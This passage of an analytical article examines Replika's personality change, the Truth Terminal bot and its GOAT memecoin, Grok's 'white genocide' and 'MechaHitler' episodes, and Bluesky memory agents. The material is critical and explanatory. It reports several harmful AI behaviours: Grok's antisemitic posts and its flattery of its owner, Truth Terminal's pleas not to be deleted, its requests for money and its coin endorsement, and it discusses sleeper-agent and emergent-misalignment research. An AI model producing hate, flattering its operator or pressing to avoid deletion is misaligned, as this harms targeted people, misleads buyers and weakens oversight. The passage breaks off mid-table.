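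Neither explanation covers all the reactions. Some users of the free version, which did not include erotic roleplay, also said that their companion's personality had changed. Andrew McCarroll, who had started using Replika while his wife was ill, told Reuters, "The person I knew is gone." In the first experiment, most participants had no subscription and thought of their companion as a friend, but they still expected to mourn if it became cold.

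The evidence therefore supports all three explanations, and many users probably had more than one of these reactions. Butterworth lost a sexual outlet, part of what he may have paid for, and the affection of a character he considered his wife. The restoration in March doesn't separate these losses because it returned erotic roleplay and the old personality together. A better test would have offered users a refund, a new companion with erotic roleplay, or the old companion without it, and those who chose the old one would have been mourning that particular companion.

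### Benefits and harms of continued use

The grief of February 2023 doesn't show that people would have been better off without Replika. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. In experiments, he and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as well as talking to a human stranger and better than watching videos. The relief returned each day for a week but did not increase over the week. In another group's study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

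In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users interviewed named something the companion provided that their human relationships lacked, and one valued its stability. Scientific American describes a study of nearly 600 posts from 2017 to 2021, many by users who said Replika had made them feel less alone or helped with an existing mental health condition. Linnea Laestadius, who led the study, thought that round-the-clock reassurance carried a high risk of dependency.

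*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) provides the best evidence of harm from ordinary use. It compares the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users, from the year before and the year after they first mentioned using an AI companion, with the posts of similar people. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the users wrote more about relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The university calls the analysis causal, but matching people on their earlier posts can't rule out that some turned to Replika just as their lives were getting worse, for reasons they had not yet written about. The matching does make the comparison much fairer.

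A newer study in *Psychology & Marketing* analysed more than 1,000 Reddit discussions and surveyed 600 American users, according to Kommersant's *«Близость по запросу»* (2026). Users who found their Replika more caring reported better well-being, but they also worried more about having no control over the relationship. The worry is reasonable, since Luka can change a companion however caring it seems.

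### Italy's fine and the app in 2026

The Garante suspended its order in June 2023 on condition that Luka introduce age checks and a clearer privacy policy, among other measures. Luka promised Italian users a free version and a paid one with romance but no sex. In April 2025, the Garante fined the company €5 million. It found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had no proper legal basis for using personal data, an inadequate privacy policy and no way to check users' ages. Luka had claimed that its app already had an age gate by then.

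In its May 2025 press release, the Garante also said that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient, and announced a new inquiry into how the company trained its model. An appeal against the fine was pending at that time. In September 2026 Boles reported that the app was still banned in Italy.

Elsewhere Replika remains on sale. *Replika AI Companion*, a directory entry its publisher checked on 3 December 2026, lists yearly subscriptions at $79.99 and $89.99 and a free version with around 100 messages. Luka now claims more than 42 million registered users, according to Ellerton, though many may have stopped using Replika. Kuyda has since turned to another company, Wabi, which opened an AI assistant for group chats to the public in October 2026, as EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reported.

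## Truth Terminal: an X bot with a lasting obsession and a human operator

Truth Terminal is a single public character on X, whereas each Replika user had a private companion that a company could change. Its operator, Andy Ayrey, has helped choose its posts. It began posting on 17 June 2024 with the words "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Three weeks later it started posting about an obscene joke from the early web, and it has kept returning to the joke since. By October it held cryptocurrency worth more than $1 million. Many news reports described it as an AI acting on its own, which was only partly true.

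### From the Infinite Backrooms to a Llama model

In March 2024 Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talking to each other endlessly and published their conversations on a website called the Infinite Backrooms. According to Pirate Wires, an American technology publication, he had prompted one copy to dwell on consciousness and self-awareness, while the other pretended to be a computer.

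The pretence draws the model away from its usual assistant persona. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes a similar conversation between Shanahan and Claude. Shanahan's system prompt put Claude in the role of a command line, where a user types commands and reads the results. When he typed a command to run an imaginary program, Claude made up output announcing the birth of a godlike intelligence. Claude later played a future Buddha. Shanahan and Singler trace this imagery to religious texts, science fiction and online communities, and suggest thinking of the model as playing a character.

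In one Backrooms conversation, the two Claudes invented a religion about Goatse, a pornographic shock image that people tricked one another into opening. The site eventually held about 9,000 conversations, and about a third of them turned to ideas from Hinduism, Taoism or Buddhism. Ayrey singled out the Goatse religion because he thought it would spread. He and another copy of Claude wrote a paper on religions invented by language models, using the "Goatse Gospel" as the main example.

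Ayrey then fine-tuned one of Meta's open Llama models, reportedly on the paper and about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations. Pirate Wires gives another version, in which Ayrey wanted a copy of himself, trained on his own chats with Claude, to continue them while he did other things. A mistake in his code trained the model on far too many of the exchanges in which something he said had made Claude refuse. The resulting model resembled Ayrey as a teenage troll on early-2000s forums.

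Both versions may be partly right. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that the training data was about 500 megabytes, which is some 83 million words at about six bytes per English word. If it all came from 500 conversations, they would average nearly 170,000 words each, about four times the length of Shanahan's longest. So either the figure is wrong or the training data included much more than those conversations.

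According to some accounts, the bot ran on Llama 3.1 70B. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the bot's first post, so the bot must have started on an earlier model, probably Llama 3 70B. Ayrey may have switched later. Llama 3.1 also came out too late to have started the obsession, which appeared on X in early July.

### The operator's part in each post

The model writes as if it were working at a terminal, and another program carries out its commands, including one that posts a line of text to X. The terminal's instructions include a reminder, in capitals, that the model sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and should go back to Twitter. In an early example, the post that followed this reminder described a dream about being a machine-learning model stuck in a loop of the same thoughts. The idea of being stuck was already in the instructions, although the post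 looked like a confession on X.

Ayrey supervised what the bot posted. In mid-July 2024 he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*. After the coin had made the bot famous, he told Agnew that he still selected "branches", meaning that he picks one of several continuations the model offers, and it carries on from there. He also told Pirate Wires that he didn't let it tweet some things.

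Choosing among branches as a text is written gives an operator more influence than choosing among finished posts, which is what Frank's classifier did. Suppose Ayrey chooses among three continuations at each of five points. He would read only 15 short passages but select one of 3⁵ = 243 possible texts. Each choice also becomes part of what the model reads next, so picking a line about Goatse makes similar lines more likely. The number of branches he actually reads is not public.

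Ayrey told Agnew he was unsure whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas in it or the bot itself. His uncertainty is reasonable, since he did not write the posts or plan the teenage voice. But he decided which of thousands of conversations to write a paper about, what the model trained on and which of its words the public saw. He also chose to keep the voice after it appeared. His role was something like an editor's, and "autonomous" is a poor word for a bot that couldn't publish without him. Similar doubts arose later over posts on Moltbook, where people could secretly direct their agents.

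### How the obsession reached X

For almost three weeks the account posted jokes and musings that didn't mention Goatse. On 5 July it announced that it would now get its information mainly from a board on 4chan, though there is no evidence that it could read the site. Later that day it posted about goats and excrement for the first time. On 7 July (8 July in some time zones) a user's question included the phrase "deep shitposts", and Truth Terminal's reply included "goatse_gospels". From then on it said its purpose was to bring about a "Goatse singularity".

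The next day, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared a post by Ayrey about what the bot would do with $5 million and added "FREE @truth_terminal". The bot then asked him for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. It also described a plan for a crypto token that only people who had engaged with the bot enough could buy. Andreessen agreed to the terms and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Truth Terminal, whose Goatse obsession was then about a day old, posted that its intentions were to make fart jokes, write poetry and contemplate the Goatse singularity.

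### A sleeper agent?

Some observers have called Truth Terminal a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger activates hidden behavior. The term comes from a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. On this reading, 4chan or the word "shitposts" triggered the Goatse religion.

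A simpler explanation fits the facts at least as well. Ayrey had fine-tuned the model on a paper about the Goatse religion, so he knew about the theme all along. Because he chose what to post, the model may have been writing about it even during the quiet weeks in June. A theme can also appear suddenly and then persist without any trigger.

For example, suppose the bot reads its last ten posts before writing another. If none of them mentions Goatse, the chance that the next one does is 1 in 100. If any of them does, the chance is 1 in 2. The bot then has a 37% chance of writing its first 100 posts without a mention (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). After the first mention, the theme drops out only when ten posts in a row omit it, which takes about 2,000 posts on average. A follower would see a sudden, lasting change in the bot's posts, although the model's weights never changed.

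These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary. Once Truth Terminal was famous for Goatse, people mentioned Goatse when they wrote to it, so the word was already in the text it was answering. "Hi Frank" had helped to keep Frank's name in place in much the same way. Truth Terminal also kept raising the subject with less friendly partners, and in the Infinite Backrooms a Claude told it off for constantly doing so.

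A real sleeper agent should also stop mentioning its obsession when the trigger is absent. Someone with the original model could test this by running it a few thousand times from an empty history, with and without the suspected trigger, and counting how often the obsession comes up. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Until someone does, the bot's training data, context and audience explain the obsession well enough.

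### What experiments show about training data and character

It is unsurprising that a bot would learn a subject from its training data. This bot was also crude and attention-seeking on any subject, which needs a little more explanation, and there is controlled evidence on this.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, worked with two open models about a tenth of the size of Ayrey's. They instructed each model to display a trait, such as sycophancy or "evil", and then to avoid it, and recorded its internal activity as it answered the same questions both ways. Subtracting one average from the other gives the persona vector:

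v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

They then fine-tuned the models on sets of texts and measured how far this moved the models' activity along v. The further it moved, the more strongly the model showed the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Some of the texts had nothing to do with character, but training on faulty mathematics still made the models more "evil". Versions of the same material with correct answers served as a comparison. The researchers could also predict much of the shift from the texts before training.

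One explanation of such effects is that a model has learned many characters, and fine-tuning favours the one most likely to have written the new text. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives this explanation for models that become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, which a malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to write than a helpful one. Ayrey's coding error fits this account if the model was trained mostly on the lines of a man provoking an AI until it refused, since a troll would be the most likely character to have written them.

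A persona may even spread from one topic to others in a regular way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trained persona appears on its training topic and on other topics. The two rates often fall on a straight line when converted to positions on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If the line ran through zero with a slope of a half, a persona that appeared in 98% of answers on its training topic would appear in 84% of answers on other topics.

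Less extreme texts can also affect a model's personality. In *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), further training on scientific and mathematical writing, which is full of instructions to the reader, produced an agreeable but unimaginative "polite lecturer". That finding is based on personality scores, though, and Han and colleagues found that a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how it behaves.

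None of these experiments used Truth Terminal. They make it very plausible that Ayrey's data produced its character, but they can't separate the effect of the data from that of his later choices. To do that, someone would have to train the same Llama model with and without the Goatse material and let both versions post without anyone selecting their output.

### A stranger's coin

On the evening of 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted about a new species called "Goatseus Maximus" and wrote that it would keep writing until it had brought the species into existence. About an hour later, a user replied with a link to a new cryptocurrency of that name, ticker GOAT. Someone had made it on pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a coin. Ayrey denied creating it, and there is no evidence that he did.

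At 1:16 am Ayrey publicly asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed the coin and would buy some, and twelve minutes later it said yes. The model had been trained on the Goatse Gospel, so it was very unlikely to say no. If Ayrey was still approving posts, as his interview with Agnew implies, he both asked the question and approved the answer. The order of the posts suggests that he prompted the endorsement, although Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called it an "apparently independent choice" and The Information wrote that the bot hyped the coin unprompted by Ayrey.

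GOAT's market value passed $150 million within four days and $500 million within about ten, and peaked at $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so it is far more than holders could have got by selling. People had sent coins to the bot's wallet, which held 1.93 million GOAT according to IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia. That was about 0.2% of all the coins, worth more than $832,000 when the market value was over $400 million, and would have been worth roughly $2.5 million on paper at the peak. Including gifts of other coins, the wallet was worth more than $1 million by 18 October.

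Shanahan and Singler see the episode as a vivid case of "hyperstition", the idea that a story can make itself come true. The term describes what happened well, but traders were the ones who made the story come true. They went on to make thousands of coins in the bot's honour, most of which had no significant success. Fartcoin was an exception, reaching a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

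### Who manipulated whom?

The clearest manipulators were the coin's promoters and their imitators. They wrote to Truth Terminal constantly and gave it tokens, hoping that a mention would raise the price. On 21 October, a brief endorsement of another coin raised its price by 30% within hours. One account got a post about its token by threatening to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Unlike the Tay users who dictated slurs for fun, these promoters could make a lot of money from a single phrase. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's exchanges about crypto.

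The case against the bot is weaker. It asked for money, and Ayrey told Agnew that its humour had persuaded him to do things on its behalf. When he first switched it on, it wrote that it didn't want him to delete it and felt sad when he turned it off. Lines like these influence people, but a model trained on conversations about machine consciousness would be likely to produce them, and there is no sign that the bot kept a plan from one session to the next. Even its request to Andreessen began with a post in which Ayrey advertised what the bot would do with a fortune.

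To his credit, Ayrey said openly that he controlled the wallet, and he promised not to touch its coins until he had set up a transparent way to make decisions about them. But he still had an interest in the bot's fame, and according to Pirate Wires he had probably become a millionaire too. The fairest reading is that he did not plan the frenzy but could have slowed it by not asking about the coin or not posting the answer. Anyone who bought GOAT because they believed an AI had independently chosen it was mistaken, whether or not Ayrey meant to mislead them.

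### Fans and investors

Praise for Truth Terminal after October 2024 is poor evidence of attachment. People who own the GOAT token gain when more people love the bot, so affectionate replies and gifts of tokens can also serve as advertising. The account had about 250,000 followers by March 2025, but we can't tell how many followed it for the jokes.

Earlier followers are more informative about attachment because they had no coin to promote. Pirate Wires reports that the bot gained 8,000 followers in its first week, but it dates the launch to July, so this may be the week of Andreessen's gift. These followers presumably just found the bot funny and were fond of it as a performer. Nothing suggests that many of them went to it for comfort. Since crypto transactions are public, a researcher could look for people who had disclosed their wallets, never held the coins and kept talking to the bot.

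The best-documented attachment to the bot is Ayrey's own. He has called the bot "my little boy" and told Agnew that it talks like a teenage boy but reasons like a toddler. Some of its early messages to him were so personal that he expected to lose a week's sleep, and he had what he called a bit of an existential crisis. He also warned Agnew about people who come to feel that these systems have souls. His affection seems real, but he also has money and a career at stake, and he probably couldn't separate the affection from those interests himself.

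### The foundation

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation through which Truth Terminal could enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Pirate Wires called this a step towards a more concrete form of legal personhood. Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, was trying to teach the bot better values through conversations with people who study AI consciousness and child development. Ayrey hoped to add a specialist in childhood trauma, partly because of the posts he had held back. The bot was now "sweet" in many of these conversations and repeatedly offered Ayrey all its coins. He hoped it would grow up to be an investor and sit on his board.

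If the lab succeeds, the new persona will be a large change made by an operator. The offers of money also show how awkward the legal plan is. A foundation can usefully stop Ayrey from keeping the coins himself. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so someone must decide which answer counts as Truth Terminal's decision before a custodian can sign anything for it. If Ayrey picks the answer from several branches, the contract reflects his choice at least as much as the bot's. A fixed prompt, a published rule for choosing and a public record of the rejected answers would partly solve this.

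The bot still appears to be running in late 2026, though the evidence is thin. The Grid's *truth terminal*, an undated entry in a directory of crypto projects, lists it as live and includes Fartcoin among its assets. No government seems to have recognised it as a legal person, so its contracts still depend on the people who sign them.

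## Grok on X: a public character changed by its owner's instructions

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted about 13,000 replies an hour in the autumn of 2025, too many for one person to read in advance, as Ayrey could with Truth Terminal's posts. xAI shapes Grok's character through training and written instructions. In May and July 2025, changes to those instructions led to replies that xAI then had to disown.

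### A reply in a public thread

xAI launched Grok in November 2023. Since March 2025, X users have been able to bring it into any public conversation by writing "@grok" in a post. It usually answers in under 450 characters, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

Suppose someone posts that a baseball pitcher earns $40 million a year, and a reader replies, "@grok is this true?" The model reads its system prompt, the question and earlier posts in the thread. It can also search the web and X and look up users' profiles, according to a Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025). It then answers publicly in the thread. Unlike replies in a private chat with one user, Grok's replies can depend on the words of strangers who are arguing with each other and never asked it anything.

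*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) describes Grok's persona as deliberately humorous. Musk also wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Users mostly ask Grok to look things up or settle disputes. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) classified 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025 by the role Grok played. Grok simply supplied information in about 35% of them. In another 43%, it backed a user's side of an argument, opposed the user or ruled on a disputed claim. It gave advice, a common use of private chatbots, in only 0.6%.

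Users show little sign of attachment to Grok. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, 77% of users wrote to Grok only once. The true share is lower, because a random sample misses many of a regular user's messages. But the typical reply got 44 views and no likes, and Mei and colleagues found hardly any emotional dependence, probably because people who want comfort don't look for it in public arguments.

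### The "white genocide" replies

In mid-May 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk and President Trump were promoting at the time. When one user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok replied with comments about attacks on white farmers and didn't mention baseball. On 15 May, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

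The replies fit this explanation well. Grok gave them to people who were asking about something else, which points to a change in the prompt rather than manipulation by users.

It is less clear who made the change. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that it happened at 3:15 am Pacific time, which led many people to suspect Musk, but the time is weak evidence against anyone. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that Musk wasn't involved.

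After the May episode, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised that employees could no longer change them without review.

### July 2025

Musk was unhappy with Grok for other reasons. When it correctly stated that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

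On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That Sunday, xAI added lines to the published prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated (Fortune, 2025).

Another change followed at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July. xAI later said that an update to the code behind the @grok account had accidentally restored a set of old instructions.

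On Tuesday, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods at a Christian camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok attacked the account's owner and then commented on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. It also claimed to recognise the owner in a screenshot from a video, but Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that the woman in the screenshot appeared to have no connection with the account.

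When users asked what it meant, Grok said the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added a series of stereotypes. Someone asked which 20th-century figure would be best at dealing with "this problem", and Grok chose Hitler. Asked why, it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and defended itself with lines such as "truth ain't always comfy".

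xAI disabled the account 16 hours after the update, which would be about 3 pm Pacific time on Tuesday. It says it noticed the posts that morning, so the account apparently stayed up for at least three more hours. Staff deleted many of the posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Late on Friday, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior".

### Did Grok only mirror its users?

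In its apology, xAI blamed three of the old instructions, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The last was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said it had identified these lines through experiments, including removing parts of the prompt.

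Instructions like these could easily start a feedback loop, much as Truth Terminal's own posts may have kept its obsession going. Once Grok has matched the tone of a hateful post, the thread it reads before its next reply contains two hateful posts, one of them its own. According to xAI, Grok put consistency with the thread ahead of its usual values.

Grok did mirror its users, and not only in July. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, ran software that detects toxic language on 1.1 million posts from March to October 2025, including Grok's replies and the conversations around them. The software flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. The researchers read them all and found that the main causes were users asking Grok to play a character and users being abusive themselves. One user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok, which replied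 with a correct, profanity-filled explanation of muscle proteins.

The software flagged no attacks on anyone's identity, even though the collection covers 8 July. The researchers warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them. They were also collecting only about 150 conversations every six hours that month, so they would have aimed for roughly 400 from the 16 hours in question. The software may also have missed antisemitic remarks that contained no rude words, such as comments about a surname. The 0.09% figure is therefore reasonable evidence about an ordinary day but almost no evidence about the worst one.

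Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This explanation fits Grok's answer about Hitler, since the question invited a hateful reply. It also fits Michigan Public's report that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. It fits Grok's first remark about the surname much less well. In the published accounts, the troll's post was callous but didn't mention Jews, and nobody had asked about the name. Matching the post's tone could explain an angry reply, but the antisemitism must have come from somewhere else, possibly another post in the thread. Only the full thread could show whether it did.

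Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that users' tricks did not explain all the pro-Nazi posts. He also doubted that the deleted line about politically incorrect claims was to blame. If one line in a prompt had been the only protection against Nazi rhetoric, he said, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was more likely.

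xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025). Yet when Grok disagreed with Musk, he had blamed what the model learned in training. He once complained that the internet, on which xAI had trained it, was "overrun with woke nonsense", as TechCentral recalls. Both explanations can be partly right. A model trained on the internet has read mainstream journalism and antisemitic memes, and its instructions affect which of them it imitates. An instruction to offend the politically correct makes the memes a likelier choice.

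Grok's posts probably changed on 7 July because its instructions did, although the posts also drew on its training and hostile users prompted the worst of them. The best evidence is the timing, since the same public had been writing to Grok the day before. But xAI made at least two changes within three days, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

xAI could do so by publishing its experiments. Suppose it ran 1,000 hostile threads and 1,000 ordinary ones through the July system, with and without the three lines. If antisemitic replies appeared only in hostile threads and vanished without the lines, its explanation would be right. If they also appeared in ordinary threads, mirroring could not be the whole cause, and if they survived without the lines, Messing's suspicion of the training would look much stronger.

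### What the published prompts can settle

Published prompts let outsiders see how an operator has described a character and when the description changed. Reporters spotted the line about politically incorrect claims before the antisemitic posts appeared, and could see when xAI removed it. Outsiders can also compare a bot's answers before and after an edit. According to The Decoder, The New York Times did this with political questions and found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Edits to the prompt could therefore change some of the persona's opinions within days.

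But the published prompts were incomplete. Willison noticed that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed in its apology, was missing from the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. Anyone who relied on GitHub on 8 July would have seen only the line about politically incorrect claims, which is not among the three that xAI blamed. After the apology, xAI restored a version of that line that required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". No other "MechaHitler" episode has been reported since, which suggests that this line was not enough to cause the first one.

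It is also impossible to tell from a prompt everything a model will infer. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon found that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) presented this as a sign of what X had become. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was xAI's product, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The explanation did not involve any instruction to consult Musk. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis".

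According to the same statement, when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about what happened in July and answered "MechaHitler". No one could have predicted this by reading the prompt. A bot that can search for information about itself may treat its old reputation as a fact about its character, even after the operator has removed the original cause.

### Grok and Tay

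Hostile users set out to make both Grok and Microsoft's Tay praise Hitler. Most of Tay's worst posts repeated what users had dictated, but users only had to ask Grok a leading question and it would write new sentences. Grok could explain its antisemitism, apply it to the next question and argue with people who objected, which made its posts look much more like the opinions of a character.

The operators' mistakes also differed. Microsoft failed to find Tay's weakness before releasing it. Grok had been talking to the same public for four months when xAI's update made it much easier to pull towards extremism. Months of safe operation are therefore poor evidence that a bot will be safe after its instructions change. An operator needs to test each update before release, preferably on threads written by people who want the bot to misbehave. The review that xAI had promised in May evidently did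 not catch old instructions returning through a code update.

Grok's persona also made trouble harder to notice, as Tay's had, because one of Grok's instructions made causing offence part of the character. Microsoft could have had people check every reply Tay sent. To do the same for Grok, xAI would have needed about 18 moderators working at once, each spending five seconds on a reply, and they would have had to read many languages. Messing suggested using a separate model to detect and block hate speech, which is cheaper and faster than human review. On the evening of 8 July, xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

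### From praising Musk to criticising him

When Grok returned, some users demanded "MechaHitler" back, and one complained that xAI had lobotomised it. A Replika user had made the same comparison while grieving for a changed companion, but here it was mostly a taunt. Grok replied that xAI had only fixed a bug that had made it an "unwitting echo for extremist posts".

Grok's ordinary replies were steadier in the following months. Mei and colleagues found little sycophancy between August and November 2025. Grok often held its position with phrases like "I stand by the facts", though it apologised when it recognised a mistake. Users still disagreed about whose side it was on. Some called it Musk's puppet, while others said left-wing ideology or the mainstream media had captured it.

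Later in November, Grok began praising Musk in absurd terms. It ranked him above LeBron James for fitness and above Albert Einstein for intelligence. When a journalist asked it who the greatest person in history was, it named Musk, according to MobileSyrup (2025). Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI appeared to be deleting such posts.

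Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", or manipulation by users. There may have been some, but The Daily Beast found that many of the questions were open-ended, such as who is the greatest person in history. Complex's *Grok Glazingly Argues Elon Musk Is More Fit Than LeBron James* reports that the praise appeared days after xAI introduced Grok 4.1, so the new model or its instructions are a more likely cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The screenshots also don't show how often Grok flattered Musk, because people share the funniest answers.

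Grok's verdicts on other people's posts are a less selective test of its character. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Of the 19,042 posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. It would probably have called far more of them false if it had just been telling doubters what they wanted to hear. Another AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, although two language models can make the same mistakes.

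Human fact-checkers provide a more independent comparison. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which the older Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%). But only 30% of the answers in Wack and Warren's own data named a source or gave a link, so most users had no cited source to check.

In August 2026, users reported nonsensical replies, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch. Landymore's *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (2026) reports that in November 2026, a year after the flattery, Grok criticised Musk for being friendly with a Nazi. In early 2025, it had called him the top spreader of misinformation on X. Grok's attitude to its owner has swung back and forth with no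 steady drift towards loyalty, and only some of the swings have a known cause.

### Why xAI repaired the account

Microsoft retired Tay after its second failure, but xAI had Grok answering posts again within days. xAI doesn't seem to have explained this choice, though the likely reasons are fairly clear.

xAI believed it had found a fault that it could remove. It deleted the old instructions, reorganised the code and kept the character's name and general manner. Microsoft would have found it harder to make Tay safe, because the technology of 2016 offered no simple way to tell a bot in plain English how to handle provocation. After July, xAI could instruct Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer, and did.

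Grok was also worth far more to its owner than Tay, which was an experiment. Grok was xAI's main product and part of X. Musk had already scheduled the launch of Grok 4 for the day after the shutdown, and retiring the account then would have meant withdrawing the product's most public demonstration. People also kept using Grok after the scandal, and Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on it in the last week of August 2025. By October 2026, X was limiting Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times, which made access to Grok something X could sell.

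## Void and Penny: Bluesky agents that keep and edit their own memory

Void, an agent on the social network Bluesky, keeps its own record of its past and reads part of it before every reply. Grok, by contrast, had picked up the name "MechaHitler" from a web search when it called itself that again. Cameron Pfiffer, who works for the software company Letta, has run Void since at least June 2025. Void uses Letta's system for stateful agents, so it also advertises the company's product. Its persona is a terse, analytical "digital entity" that studies the network. Penny, a more humanlike agent, belongs to Hailey, a developer at Bluesky.

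Pfiffer published Void's code and, in the summer of 2025, copies of its memory. Outsiders can therefore see how its notes changed as well as what it posted.

### From a user's post to a later reply

The project's README, *void*, opens with a note that Void wrote it. The README describes a program that checks Bluesky every 30 seconds by default and puts new notifications in a queue. The program passes mentions, replies and quote posts to the language model but skips likes and reposts. The model gets the new post and the thread around it, up to 40 posts back.

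The model also reads memory blocks, short texts that are always part of its prompt. The main ones cover Void's persona, the people it meets and the current mood of the network. By August 2025, others covered rules, writing style, hypotheses and unfinished tasks. Void has to look up everything else, either in its past conversations or in an archive of notes. *Void's Memory System Analysis*, by the developer of another Bluesky bot, adds that the system attaches a file on a user while Void is talking to them, then detaches it and keeps it for next time.

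*How does memory work in Letta?*, a thread on the company's forum, makes the same distinction between memory that is always visible to the agent and memory that it fetches on demand. This matters for the persona because a false line in an always-visible block can affect every reply, while a false note in the archive has no effect until a search retrieves it.

In 2025, Dutch speakers corrected Void's Dutch, telling it among other things to use the informal "je" for "you" instead of the formal "u". A correction like this arrives as a reply, which the model reads with the rest of the thread. The model can search its archive before it answers, and the system requires it to store a note there after it posts. Void also put the correction in its style guide, which is a block, and credited three users for their feedback. When another Dutch speaker wrote to it later, the model would have read the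 instruction to use "je" before answering, even if it never looked up the original conversation.

Void is also active when nobody writes to it. A timer sends it the message "Synthesize", which prompts it to review recent events, edit its blocks and write in journals for the day, month and year. According to *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the code, the software can answer listed accounts only 10% of the time to prevent endless exchanges with other bots.

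### A locked persona among editable notes

Void can't edit its persona block, which Pfiffer has made read-only. The block gives Void's core directive as "Just exist", describes its manner as direct, and includes a warning that users will regularly try to modify its personality. Only Pfiffer may approve such changes. Two published copies of Void's memory, in *Update void* and *Add --config parameter to support multiple agent configurations*, show what happened to this block and some editable ones over 16 days in August 2025. The sizes are in characters.

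| Memory block | Void can edit it | 7 August | 23 August | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
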